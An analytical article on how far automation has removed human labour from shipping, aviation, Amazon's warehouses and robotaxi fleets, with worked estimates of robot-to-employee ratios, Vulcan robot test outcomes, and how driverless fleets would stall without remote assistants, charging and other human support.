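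Norway allowed a person on shore to operate one vessel in July 2025 and two in October. A trial with three began in February 2026, according to WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. But *Yara Birkeland* and the two other cargo ships run by the same company, *Marit* and *Therese*, all still had bridge crews. The operator on shore was therefore an extra worker during the trial, and the shore centre will save labour only when people leave the ships.

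Yara's figures also suggest that the ship has done less work than planned. By April 2024, it had made 175 voyages and carried 21,826 containers:

21,826 containers ÷ 175 voyages ≈ 125 containers per voyage

The ship has room for only 120 standard containers, so the total probably counts those carried in both directions. It works out to about 11,000 containers a year, whereas Yara and Kongsberg had expected the ship to replace 40,000 truck journeys a year. If each container replaced one journey, the ship replaced a little over a quarter of the journeys they expected.

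Even with its crew of three, the ship saved a lot of driving labour, because a full load would need up to 120 truck trips by road. Removing the crew would save much less labour than switching from trucks already has.

Japan is trying to automate coastal ships because many of its seafarers are close to retirement. The Nippon Foundation's MEGURI2040 programme tested automated navigation on container ships and ferries in 2022, with crews on board. A shortage of seafarers makes automation easier to accept, because automating a ship that its owner cannot crew eliminates no jobs. Unions could reply that better pay and shorter periods at sea would attract recruits.

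### What a ship's crew does besides steering

Steering is a small part of the work on many ships:

| Work | What the crew does | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Engines | Fixes leaks, pumps and filters during the voyage | Electric motors, and engineers sent from shore |
| Mooring | Handles the ropes that hold the ship to the quay | Robot arms, which *Yara Birkeland* has |
| Cargo | Checks that containers are secure and not overheating | Sensors, though nobody could tighten a loose lashing |
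| Fire and flooding | Finds the source, closes doors and fights the fire | Automatic extinguishers and pumps |
| Rescue | Picks up people in distress | Very little |

*Yara Birkeland* is an easy case because its voyage is short and its motors are electric. If a pump fails, an engineer can meet the ship at the quay. On a two-week ocean crossing, the nearest engineer may be several days away, so the ship would need spare machinery for almost everything that can break.

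The owner of a large ocean-going ship also has less to gain from removing the crew, because a ship carrying 100,000 tonnes of cargo with a crew of 20 already moves 5,000 tonnes per person. Small coastal ships have higher crew costs per tonne and are closer to help if something goes wrong, so they will probably be the first to run without crews.

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. The IMO distinguishes four degrees of autonomy:

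- **Degree one:** a ship automates some tasks, but its crew is on board and ready to take control.
- **Degree two:** someone elsewhere controls the ship, with a crew on board.
- **Degree three:** someone elsewhere controls the ship, with no crew on board.
- **Degree four:** the ship makes its own decisions and acts on them.

Unlike SAE's levels for cars, these degrees take account of where the people are, but not of how much work they do. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, an analysis based on a late draft, says the code covers remotely operated and autonomous ships even if they have a crew on board. *Yara Birkeland* could therefore fall under the code without any cut to its crew.

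The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), member states will gain experience with it before the agency develops a binding version in 2028. The IMO expects to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. gCaptain calls this a compressed timetable for an industry in which regulatory change usually takes decades.

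Until now, companies have relied on experimental approvals and arrangements with individual countries. A common code should make it easier to sail between countries that accept it, but countries do not have to accept a voluntary code.

A ship's master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even from shore. This answers the objection that nobody would be accountable for a crewless ship, but it could be a heavy burden for a master with several ships. If one catches fire, the others still need somebody's attention. Operators could call in a second person for emergencies, as long as the shore centre has one on duty.

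### Single-pilot cruise

On long flights, airlines carry three or four pilots so that two can always be at the controls. Under a proposal called extended minimum crew operations, two pilots would take off and land together but take turns flying alone during the cruise. Suppose that a 14-hour flight has 12 hours of cruise:

12 hours ÷ 2 pilots = 6 hours alone at the controls for each

Each pilot would work for eight hours and rest for six, so the airline could send two pilots instead of four. A further proposal, single-pilot operations, would put only one pilot on board.

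The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a three-year study of both ideas, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. For part of that study, Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, used simulators to examine pilots' workload, awareness and decisions in normal flight and when equipment failed. According to FLYER, the EASA study concluded that a level of safety equivalent to that of normal crews "can currently not be demonstrated" for single-pilot cruise.

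The main risks of leaving one pilot at the controls are that the pilot falls asleep, becomes ill or makes a mistake that nobody else is there to catch, according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, expects the second pilot to rest outside the flight deck. In an emergency, that pilot would have to wake up, return and understand the problem.

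EASA has paused its work on new rules. It will reconsider single-pilot cruise once manufacturers have developed and tested cockpits that can monitor a pilot's health and workload and provide an automatic backup, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*.

Pilots' unions, which have jobs to protect, welcomed the result, but it came from researchers working for the regulator, so it is harder to dismiss as self-interest. The researchers found that single-pilot cruise cannot yet be shown to be as safe as flying with a normal crew. They did not show that it is dangerous, as some headlines suggest. The international pilots' federation itself said this was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. AFM.aero (2025) reported that Airbus is expected to continue its research.

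The technical problem is therefore to replace what the second pilot does when something goes wrong. If manufacturers solve it, regulators will still have to change the rules, and many airlines will have to negotiate with their pilots. A freighter puts fewer lives at risk on board than an airliner does, but it flies over the same cities and in the same airspace.

### Cargo planes with the pilot on the ground

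Reliable Robotics, a Californian company, is starting with a much smaller aircraft. In November 2023, it flew a Cessna Caravan for 12 minutes with nobody on board. The aircraft taxied, took off and landed automatically under the command of a pilot 50 miles away, according to FreightWaves' *Reliable Robotics achieves milestone for uncrewed cargo flight*.

Reliable Robotics has not yet turned that flight into a commercial service. The FAA has accepted the requirements the company's system must meet, but the system will first enter service with one pilot on board, according to FLYING. In April 2026, the company raised $160 million to help pay for what its chief executive called a "mountain of evidence" for the FAA, according to DroneXL (2026). The FAA had not yet certified the uncrewed Caravan.

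Reliable Robotics can gather experience in the meantime through military tests and a federal pilot programme. The US Air Force agreed to buy its system for tests on an uncrewed Caravan starting in mid-2026, according to Goldstein, in *Reliable Robotics Signs Purchase Agreement With Air Force*. The company and the city of Albuquerque also run one of eight FAA pilot programmes for new kinds of aircraft, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026).

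Merlin, based in Boston, is developing a similar system that can be fitted to existing aircraft and also plans to begin with a pilot on board. Several Chinese manufacturers have designed unmanned cargo planes from scratch, and some have flown models that carry a few tonnes. A new design can leave out the cockpit, but a converted Caravan can carry a pilot during testing, and parts and mechanics for it are already available.

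Small freighters may be easier to approve than large ones because many already fly with one pilot. Reliable Robotics has to show that its system is as safe as one person, while a company that wants to remove a pilot from a large freighter has to match two. Small freighters also have more to gain, since each pilot moves so little cargo. To match the 50 tonnes per pilot of a large freighter, one remote pilot would have to supervise about 31 fully loaded Caravans:

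50 tonnes ÷ 1.6 tonnes ≈ 31 aircraft

That is far more than one person could look after if several needed help at once. Even three Caravans per remote pilot would cut the labour of flying them by two-thirds, but ground crews would still have to load, fuel and inspect each one.

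## Robots per employee in Amazon's warehouses

Even where trucks, trains and aircraft are driverless, people do most of the handling, much of it in warehouses. Amazon operates more robots than any other organisation, according to Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos y no dejó* (2026), and journalists often compare the number of robots with the number of employees. The number of robots per employee has risen quickly, but it is a poor measure of how much of the work machines do.

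### The ratio in 2012, 2021 and 2025

Amazon began its robot fleet in 2012, when it bought Kiva Systems for $775 million. Kiva made drive units, wheeled robots that slide under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker. The count in a 2025 blog post, *Amazon’s relentless march towards total global roboticization*, starts at 1,000 robots. Amazon had 350,000 robots in 2021, according to TechSpot's *Amazon hits 1 million warehouse robots, nearly matching its human workforce*. It announced its millionth on 30 June 2025 (Amazon, 2025). The company had 88,400 employees at the end of 2012, about 1,608,000 at the end of 2021 and about 1.56 million in mid-2025.

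2012: 1,000 robots ÷ 88,400 employees ≈ 0.01

2021: 350,000 robots ÷ 1,608,000 employees ≈ 0.22

2025: 1,000,000 robots ÷ 1,560,000 employees ≈ 0.64

The ratio for late 2026 is less certain because in October Amazon still put its fleet at "over one million" robots. It added an average of 162,500 robots a year between 2021 and 2025, and at that pace it would have had about 1.2 million by October 2026. Amazon's *Form 10-K* (2026) gives about 1,576,000 employees at the end of 2025, so the ratio would be about 0.76 robots per employee.

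The Independent reported in 2025 that Amazon expected to have as many robots as human staff by the end of 2026 (*Amazon Optimus Prime! Bezos’ company nears having more AI robot workers than*). To do that, Amazon would have had to add robots more than twice as fast as before.

### What counts as a robot or an employee

Drive units and robotic arms count equally in the ratio, though they save very different amounts of labour. Mohammed Khan, a senior manager at Amazon's warehouse in Tracy, California, walked about 10 miles a day when he started as a picker, collecting the items for each order, according to IBTimes UK's *'Who Knows?'* (2026). At 3 mph, that is more than three hours of walking, most of which drive units now save. Khan estimates that one Robin, an arm that sorts packages, can do the work of two to seven people.

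Nearly all of Amazon's robots must be drive units or other mobile machines. The fleet is spread over more than 300 sites, according to BTW Media. Amazon's warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, one of its most automated, has a little over 70 arms. Even if every site had 75:

300 sites × 75 arms = 22,500 arms, or about 2 percent of a million robots

Amazon expects its number of robotic arms to more than double in 2026, which could save a lot of labour but would barely change the number of robots per employee. Better software doesn't change that number, though Amazon credits DeepFleet, the AI system that directs its drive units, with cutting their travel time by 10 percent.

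The employee count has faults too, because it includes office staff. Thubron (2026), in *Amazon's latest round of layoffs hits its robotics unit*, reports that Amazon cut about 30,000 office jobs between October 2025 and January 2026, roughly 10 percent of the total. That implies about 300,000 office workers:

1,000,000 ÷ (1,560,000 − 300,000) ≈ 0.79 robots per employee outside the offices

This is still too low for the warehouses alone, since it counts people who work in Amazon's shops.

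The employee count also leaves out temporary workers and the contractors' drivers who deliver most of Amazon's parcels. If there are 400,000 such drivers, adding them lowers the ratio to about 0.60, slightly below where it started. Any estimate of how many people it takes to deliver a parcel should include these drivers, though a ratio for warehouses should not.

### Packages per employee and staff per building

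According to a Wall Street Journal analysis reposted in *Amazon's Warehouse Robots Will Soon Outnumber Human Employees* (JL, 2025), the number of packages that Amazon ships itself rose from about 175 per employee in 2015 to about 3,870, while the average number of employees per building fell to about 670, the lowest in 16 years.

The first figure looks like a 22-fold gain in productivity, but most of it has another cause. It covers only packages that Amazon handles all the way to the customer. Amazon had about 230,000 employees in 2015, so the totals are:

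175 packages × 230,000 employees ≈ 40 million packages

3,870 packages × 1.56 million employees ≈ 6 billion packages

Amazon's customers received far more than 40 million packages in 2015, but the postal service and companies such as UPS delivered most of them. Amazon then built its own delivery network. The Journal counted packages delivered by that network's contracted drivers but did not count the drivers as employees, which inflates its figure further. It also divided American packages by employees worldwide, including office staff.

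The average of 670 people per building implies about 2,300 buildings, many of them much smaller than a main warehouse. An Amazon spokesman told the Journal that newer sites, such as those for same-day delivery, need fewer employees. Opening many small sites lowers the average even if staffing at the large ones stays the same. The Tracy warehouse, by contrast, grew from about 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 3,000 in October 2026. Amazon attributes this mainly to rising demand.

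A better measure would be the number of items a warehouse handles per hour of labour, including time spent on repairs. Ocado, a British company that builds robotic grocery warehouses, has long reported something close to this. Its robots run along the top of a grid of stacked crates and lift out the ones an order needs, then people or robotic arms pick out the groceries. Ocado and Amazon both started by automating the walking that workers used to do, and are still working on automating the picking. Soft fruit makes picking harder for Ocado, but Amazon has to handle a wider range of products, because a single Amazon warehouse can hold more than a million while a supermarket sells tens of thousands.

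### One book, from truck to truck

A paperback arrives at an Amazon warehouse in a trailer, which a yard tractor or a truck driver has backed up to the dock. Amazon's robots vary from site to site, but at a highly automated one the book might take this route:

| Step | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Unloading | Conveyors carry boxes away | Take the boxes out of the trailer |
| Checking | Little | Open the box, look for damage and put the book in a plastic tote |
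| Storing | A drive unit brings shelves, and at a few sites Vulcan fills them | Put the book in a bin on the shelves |
| Rearranging stock | Sparrow, an arm, tops up partly empty totes | Deal with errors |
| Picking | A drive unit brings the shelves back | Take out the book |
| Packing | Machines make custom packages for some orders | Pack the rest |
| Sorting | Robin lifts the package onto a small drive unit | Clear jams |
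| Filling carts | Cardinal, another arm, reads the label and puts the package in the cart for the right truck | Clear jams |
| Moving carts | Proteus, a mobile robot, takes the cart to the dock | Push carts at sites without Proteus |
| Loading | Little | Load the truck |

Sparrow works with totes instead of shelves. Some newer sites use a system called Sequoia, which stores goods in totes and brings the totes to workers. Amazon claims that Sequoia makes identifying and storing goods up to 75 percent faster, according to *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang, Ekspansi Otomatisasi Bayangi Masa Depan* (2026).

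The Proteus robot can move among people without a fence. In June 2026 it worked only in dock areas, at 25 American sites, according to Davey's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12bln Europe push*. Amazon plans a European launch in the first half of 2027 for a version that can travel across the whole warehouse.

Robots do most of the work between packing and loading, probably because sealed packages are much more alike than the goods inside them. The Cardinal robotic arm can lift a package without identifying its contents. People still handle goods at nearly every step before packing.

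Amazon says robots assist with about 75 percent of its deliveries, but that figure presumably includes parcels for which a robot only carried the shelves and people did everything else.

### Vulcan's test results

Vulcan is Amazon's first robot with a sense of touch. One version stores items on the shelves, and another picks them out with a camera and a suction cup. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) describe the storing version in *Stow*. They work for Amazon but report the robot's failures in unusual detail.

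A worker takes items out of totes, removes any that are damaged or that the robots can't handle, such as liquids, and feeds the rest to three robots. Each robot keeps up to 32 items in a rack and calculates which item would fit best in which bin. One arm hooks aside the elastic bands that hold items in the bin. Another grips the new item between two paddles, pushes the bin's contents aside with a thin metal plank, and slides the item in with small conveyor belts built into the paddles.

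Amazon ran the robots in a working warehouse, and human observers checked the outcome of 100,000 recent attempts:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Item stored correctly | 85,859 |
| Item not stored, but the robot kept hold of it | 9,311 |
| Something fell on the floor | 3,767 |
| Something got damaged | 244 |
| Other fault, such as an item sticking out of the bin | 819 |

The robots succeeded 91 percent of the time when the bin already had enough space, but only 67 percent when they had to push its contents aside.

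In March 2025, the robots stored an average of 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. The comparison is reasonable because it accounts for differences between warehouses in the goods and in how full the bins are. It slightly favours the robots, since someone had already removed the items they couldn't handle.

Because one person feeds three robots, each worker can store many more items:

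3 robots × 224 items = 672 items per worker per hour, or 2.8 times as many as by hand

But people also have to pick up dropped items and deal with damaged ones. At 224 successes an hour, each robot makes about 261 attempts, and 4 percent of them end in a drop or damage:

3 robots × 261 attempts × 4 percent ≈ 31 incidents per hour

If each incident takes a minute, the three robots need about one and a half workers, and the advantage falls from 2.8 times to about 1.8 times. Repairs would reduce it further, but people also drop things, so the true advantage may be somewhat larger than this estimate. Hudson and colleagues conclude that expanding the system requires a "disproportionate focus on reducing defects".

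### Why crowded bins are hard

A robot that picks identical boxes off a conveyor can repeat the same movement all day, but Amazon's bins hold up to 10 unrelated items on average, according to Inbound Logistics' *Enter*. The warehouse's records list only each item's approximate size and weight, and new products arrive all the time. Elastic bands on the bins also partly hide the contents from the robot's cameras.

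A camera can't show how far a bag of clothes will squash or whether a heavy box will move. People find out by touch, pushing things aside with one hand and inserting the new item with the other. According to Amazon, Aaron Parness, who directs applied science there, calls ordinary industrial robots "numb and dumb" because they often don't detect when they have hit something.

Vulcan's force sensors help, but soft items still cause trouble. One soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a bin, bent downwards and slid to the floor, and the robot couldn't detect the problem. Books are particularly difficult because their pages fold back when they touch something. When picking, the robot must also find the right item among the others and remove it without dislodging them.

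Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75 percent of the items in its warehouses, according to The Robot Report. That figure is the share of items the robot can attempt, so it doesn't conflict with the 86 percent success rate for storing them.

Amazon's warehouse workers store items more than 14 billion times a year, and the company wants Vulcan to do 80 percent of this work, running more than 20 hours a day. At the speed in the test:

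14 billion × 80 percent = 11.2 billion items a year

224 items × 20 hours × 365 days ≈ 1.6 million items per robot a year

11.2 billion ÷ 1.6 million = 7,000 robots

Storing 11.2 billion items by hand takes about 26,000 full-time workers, each storing 243 items an hour for 1,800 hours a year. With the robots, Amazon would still need about 14,000 people to supply them with items and handle dropped and damaged ones. It could eliminate around 12,000 jobs by adding less than 1 percent to its fleet, and the ratio of robots to employees would hardly change.

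Amazon is still a long way from doing this. *Amazon's Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment* (Leonida, 2025) reports that the company's trial in Spokane, Washington, grew from six Vulcan robots to 30. In May 2025, Amazon planned to introduce Vulcan more widely in the United States and Germany in 2026, according to Fortune (2025). By October 2026, it had put off wider use until 2027.

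### Shreveport and the withdrawal of Blue Jay

Amazon designed its Shreveport warehouse around robots. The building opened in 2024, covers 3 million square feet and uses eight robotic systems. Products move through it 25 percent faster than through other sites.

Faster movement does not prove that the building needs fewer people. But Amazon also says its next-generation warehouses are about 25 percent more productive, according to IBTimes UK. If that means output per worker:

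1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80

A warehouse designed for robots in this way would need about 20 percent fewer people for the same output, which is a substantial saving but still leaves most of the workforce in place.

In October 2025, Amazon unveiled Blue Jay, a ceiling-mounted robot with several arms meant to speed up same-day deliveries, but dropped it a few months later. According to Thubron, the robot was expensive to make, and its ceiling mounting made it complicated to install. Drive units spread much more easily because a warehouse can add them one at a time.

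### The plans leaked in 2025

The New York Times, citing internal documents, reported in October 2025 that Amazon's automation team aimed to automate 75 percent of operations. The company expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 (Nusca, 2025, *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*) and about 600,000 by 2033. Automation would save about 30 cents per item, according to Prosper Show, which quotes the newspaper. In 2024, executives told the board they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to the American workforce.

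To double sales in nine years with the same staff, Amazon would have to raise output per worker by about 8 percent a year:

1.08⁹ ≈ 2

That is a demanding target. A warehouse like Shreveport, with its 25 percent gain, would provide about three years' worth.

Amazon has almost 1.2 million employees in the United States, so doubling its sales with no gain in output per worker would take about 1.2 million more. The 600,000 that the documents attribute to automation is only half of that increase. Part of the other half would be unnecessary even without automation, because a company that sells twice as much does not need twice as many managers.

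Amazon replied that the documents reflected one team's view, not its overall hiring strategy. This may be true, but executives were telling the board they hoped for much the same thing.

Amazon's headcount rose by about 1 percent in 2025, although the company began cutting office jobs. For the 2026 holiday season, it announced 300,000 temporary jobs in the United States, up from 250,000 the year before, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. That is a 20 percent increase, while Amazon (2026) reported that North American sales rose 6 percent in the third quarter. Robots have not removed the need for extra people at the busiest time of year. But temporary hiring is little evidence of what will happen to permanent jobs, and the documents' first deadline is still a year away.

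### Replacing workers and absorbing growth

Amazon's robots have taken over particular tasks, such as walking between shelves and sorting packages, but the company's growth has so far kept its total workforce from shrinking much.

Between 2012 and 2021, Amazon's robot fleet and workforce both grew greatly. Since then the fleet has nearly tripled, while the total workforce has fallen 2 percent, from 1,608,000 to 1,576,000. Amazon has cut more than 57,000 office jobs since late 2022, so warehouse employment has probably stayed roughly level while sales have grown. Robots were not the only reason for this, because Amazon hired heavily during the pandemic and may have had more people than it needed in 2021.

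Like Rio Tinto, Amazon can reduce its workforce without layoffs, because many warehouse workers leave every year and it does not have to replace them.

Some of the gain in output may come from people working faster. A study in the *ILR Review* compared Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses, using records from 2016 to 2019. The robotic ones had 40 percent fewer severe injuries but 77 percent more minor ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots but Expert Claims They Could* (2026). The researchers found evidence that a faster pace contributed to the minor injuries. In unverified online comments, workers described picking targets two or three times as high as those at conventional sites. Amazon answers that its recordable injury rate fell by 43 percent between 2019 and 2025, but that company-wide figure doesn't separate robotic sites from the others.

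The work of repairing robots and handling errors has grown with the fleet. At Tracy, Briana Brager, a former picker, trained intensively for two weeks for a job watching for stopped machines and stuck packages and sending colleagues to deal with them. Neisha Cruz, also a former picker, monitors mobile robots across the United States from an office in Arizona and earns about two and a half times her starting pay. An Amazon executive told Fortune (2025) that a warehouse with more robots could employ a thousand people or more, because it would process more orders and so produce more errors for people to fix.

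These jobs are better paid, but there are not many of them. Amazon says its advanced sites have about 30 percent more maintenance, reliability and engineering jobs. A manager at one heavily automated warehouse said that about 100 of its 2,500 employees had jobs overseeing the robots, according to Futurism's *Warehouse Pigs* (2025). If the 30 percent increase applied to those 100 jobs:

100 − (100 ÷ 1.30) ≈ 23 additional jobs

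If the same warehouse were also 25 percent more productive, matching its output without the newer robots would take about 625 more people. There would then be about one new technical job for every 27 jobs avoided.

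## What happens to driverless fleets when human support stops

Automated fleets need far fewer workers than they replace, but they still stop without human help. Two robotaxi fleets have already stopped on public streets for lack of support. In San Francisco, remote assistants could not keep up with the cars' requests. In Wuhan, China, the cars seem to have lost contact with the company's computers.

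### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

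The backlog is a little surprising, because the total amount of work looks manageable. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide two months later. If every one of those 7,000 crossings had produced a request, and each request had taken an agent a full minute:

7,000 minutes ÷ 60 ≈ 117 hours of work

117 hours ÷ 70 agents ≈ 1.7 hours per agent

The agents could have done this in an afternoon if the requests had arrived evenly, but the lights went out across much of the city at once, and the agents also had to cover other cities. Each agent may answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey says the company plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day. Such records are much better for predicting demand on an ordinary Saturday than during a blackout.

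Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times during the December power outage, according to Wang (2026), in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*. The company had only 800 to 1,000 cars in the city, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, so this is an average of 1.6 to 2 stops per car. SFCTA reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is larger than the fleet and must be a count of stops.

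At least three Waymos obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City staff had trouble reaching Waymo, which took almost an hour to respond in one case. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders handled at least two of those retrievals. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency department, complained at a hearing in March that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars. Waymo agreed that responders were moving its vehicles too often.

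Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. The service resumed on Sunday evening, according to Fortune (2025).

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. After the blackout, it began sending all its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. These changes should help in the next power cut, but in an earthquake the cars would need help with different problems, again all at once. Waymo would not tell the city how long its stopped cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster.

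### The Wuhan stop

The Wuhan stop was more sudden. From 20:57 on 31 March 2026, Baidu's Apollo Go cars halted on main roads and elevated expressways, according to a police statement relayed by TechNode (2026). Some stopped in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The police reported no injuries, but online videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

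The police confirmed the stop and blamed a "system failure", but the exact cause is still unclear. 凤凰网 describes the failure as a fault in Baidu's cloud system. The Straits Times reported that neither Baidu nor the government had published details by late July.

*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) gives the most detailed account from a passenger. Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated ring road, and a 20-minute trip took him nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. After about half an hour, the car played a recording that attributed the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency-call system responded. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a break in communication between the cars and Baidu's computers was more likely than a fault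 in the driving software. Lu's account fits this explanation, because his car could evidently still drive.

Passengers had trouble getting help, too. One man pressed the emergency button several times, but the system cut him off each time. He called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网.

Wuhan had hundreds of Apollo Go cars, so some may have kept running that evening. But if Zhu is right, the stop is the best public evidence of how quickly a robotaxi fleet can fail when it loses its connection. Chinese authorities later proposed a road-safety law with rules for autonomous vehicles and their makers, according to OECD's *Autonomous Vehicle Malfunction in Wuhan Prompts Chinese Road Safety Law Reform* (2026).

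### Safe without help and useful without help

When companies say their driverless vehicles are safe without remote help, they usually mean that the vehicle can bring itself to a safe stop. As Interiano told Markey, an Aurora truck that gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. If that works, nobody gets hurt, but the load doesn't arrive.

The robotaxi companies have made similar choices. If a Waymo cannot keep a stable connection, it looks for a safe place to pull over. Motional's cars also stop when they lose their connection, partly because the company wants to know what its fleet is doing. Nuro's cars enter what the company calls a safe state. Senator Edward J. Markey's office concludes that a car without a connection is in effect designed to stop working until the connection returns.

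Zoox will also take robotaxis out of service when its remote staff have too much to do. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the number of cars on the road depends on how many remote staff are working. If none were working, the same policy would take every car out of service.

The companies have prepared well for smaller failures. Waymo has four remote-assistance centres, and if one goes down, its system automatically passes the work to the others. Zoox has more than one centre so that it can keep operating during a fire drill, for example. These backups would not help if the staff of every centre stopped work at the same time.

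Crash rates measure how safe a vehicle is, but not how useful it would be without human support. The best measure of that usefulness would be the share of trips that vehicles finish without any human help, which none of these companies publishes.

### One day without remote assistants

A rough estimate is possible for Waymo. Suppose that every remote assistant stopped answering, while the network, the chargers and the depot staff carried on as usual. In February 2026, each of Waymo's 3,000 cars drove about 190 miles a day, based on figures from Waymo. The company's cars in California later had about 4.9 assistance stops per 1,000 miles:

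190 miles × 4.9 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.93 stops per car per day

This does not mean that 93 percent of the cars would stop. On an ordinary day, some cars have two or three such stops and others have none. If the stops happen independently and at a steady rate, a car's chance of getting through the day without one is e^−0.93, or about 39 percent. The share that would halt is therefore:

1 − e^−0.93 ≈ 0.61

That is about 1,800 of the 3,000 cars. Half the fleet would have stopped after about 18 hours. The result also holds for the larger fleet of November 2026, because its 4,488 cars drive 6 million miles a week, which is almost exactly the same distance per car.

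The 61 percent is an upper estimate because it assumes that no car would ever get moving again by itself. Waymo's cars resolve most of their requests before an agent answers, but California's count leaves out the quickest requests and those made on the move, so a smaller share of the counted stops would probably clear unaided. Nobody outside Waymo knows the share, but it makes a big difference:

| Stops that clear without help | Lasting stops per car per day | Cars halted within a day |
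|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 61 percent |
| Half | 0.47 | 37 percent |
| Nine in ten | 0.09 | 9 percent |

The estimate also applies a Californian rate to the whole country, which matters less because more than half of Waymo's cars were in California in September. The 61 percent would fall to about 50 if cars in other states stopped half as often, and rise to about 71 if they stopped twice as often.

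The estimate could be too low because it assumes that cars stop independently of one another. A car that stops in a junction can trap the cars behind it, as happened in San Francisco, and with no assistants, the first few hundred stopped cars would block many streets.

### What would fail next

Remote assistance is only one kind of support. If all the people left, the others would run out at very different speeds. The times below are rough guesses for a robotaxi:

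| Support | Time until most cars stop without it |
|---|---|
| Network connection | Minutes |
| Remote advice | A day to a few weeks |
| Charging | One or two days |
| Cleaning of sensors | Days to weeks, depending on the weather |
| Tyres | About seven months |
| Repair and calibration of sensors | Months |
| Maps, spare parts and road repair | Months to years |

Driverless fleets need people for charging as much as for advice. Waymo's older cars, electric Jaguars, can go roughly 230 miles on a full battery when new, and the average car drives 190 miles a day. If nobody plugged them in, almost all of them would be flat within two days. So even if the cars could resolve nine in ten stops without help, the fleet would hardly last longer.

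Tyres last much longer. If a set lasts 40,000 miles:

40,000 miles ÷ 190 miles per day ≈ 210 days

Some cars would have a puncture long before that, but most would have stopped for other reasons first.

Maps stay accurate until the roads change. Without people there would be no new road works, which have caused Waymo a lot of trouble, but nobody would clear fallen trees or fill potholes either.

Driverless fleets also depend on the people who run the power grid and the phone network. A Waymo with a full battery can drive through a blackout, as many did in San Francisco, but it could not recharge, and the phone masts would stop working once their backup power ran out. Even a fleet that needed no support staff would stop within days if the grid failed.

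### A robotaxi, a mine truck and an ore train

The order is different for vehicles on closed sites:

| | Robotaxi | Mine truck | Ore train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses its connection | Pulls over | Stops safely | Stops at the end of the track it has permission to use |
| First person it misses | Remote assistant | Excavator operator | Controller or driver |
| Energy (guess) | One to two days | About a day on diesel | A few days |
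| Roads or track (guess) | Years | Days to weeks | Months to years |
| Last useful trip ends | Within two days | Within about an hour | Within about a day and a half |

Driverless haul trucks rarely need human guidance, so one controller can supervise about 25 of them at Greater Nammuldi. But at most mines, a person operates the excavator that loads the trucks. If the excavator operators left, each truck would dump its last load, drive back to the excavator and wait. A circuit often takes less than an hour, so the mine would stop producing long before any truck ran out of fuel.

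If excavators could also run by themselves, the next problem would be fuel, except at mines such as Yimin, where stations swap the trucks' batteries. Road damage would probably be the problem after that. Rocks fall off trucks and heavy wheels cut ruts, so graders and bulldozers work on haul roads all the time. A rough patch can stop a driverless truck.

Rio Tinto's ore trains would run a little longer. If a controller had already set the route of a loaded train heading for the coast, the signalling system could let it continue after everyone left, and its 28,000 tonnes of ore might get most of the way to the port. In 2019, though, the trains still needed drivers inside the ports and at the start of each automatic run. The longest round trip took about 36 hours, so all the trains would have stopped by then.

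Many trains would stop earlier, because nobody could check a train that had halted for a dragging part, and a car abandoned on a level crossing could hold up every train approaching it.

In each of these vehicles, something other than the driving software would fail first. The mine truck would be the first to stop being useful because somebody has to load it every time, even though it drives in the simplest surroundings and needs the least advice.

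### AI as the remote adviser

AI could plausibly do the remote assistants' work, because most of it is looking at pictures and answering questions, which doesn't require hands.

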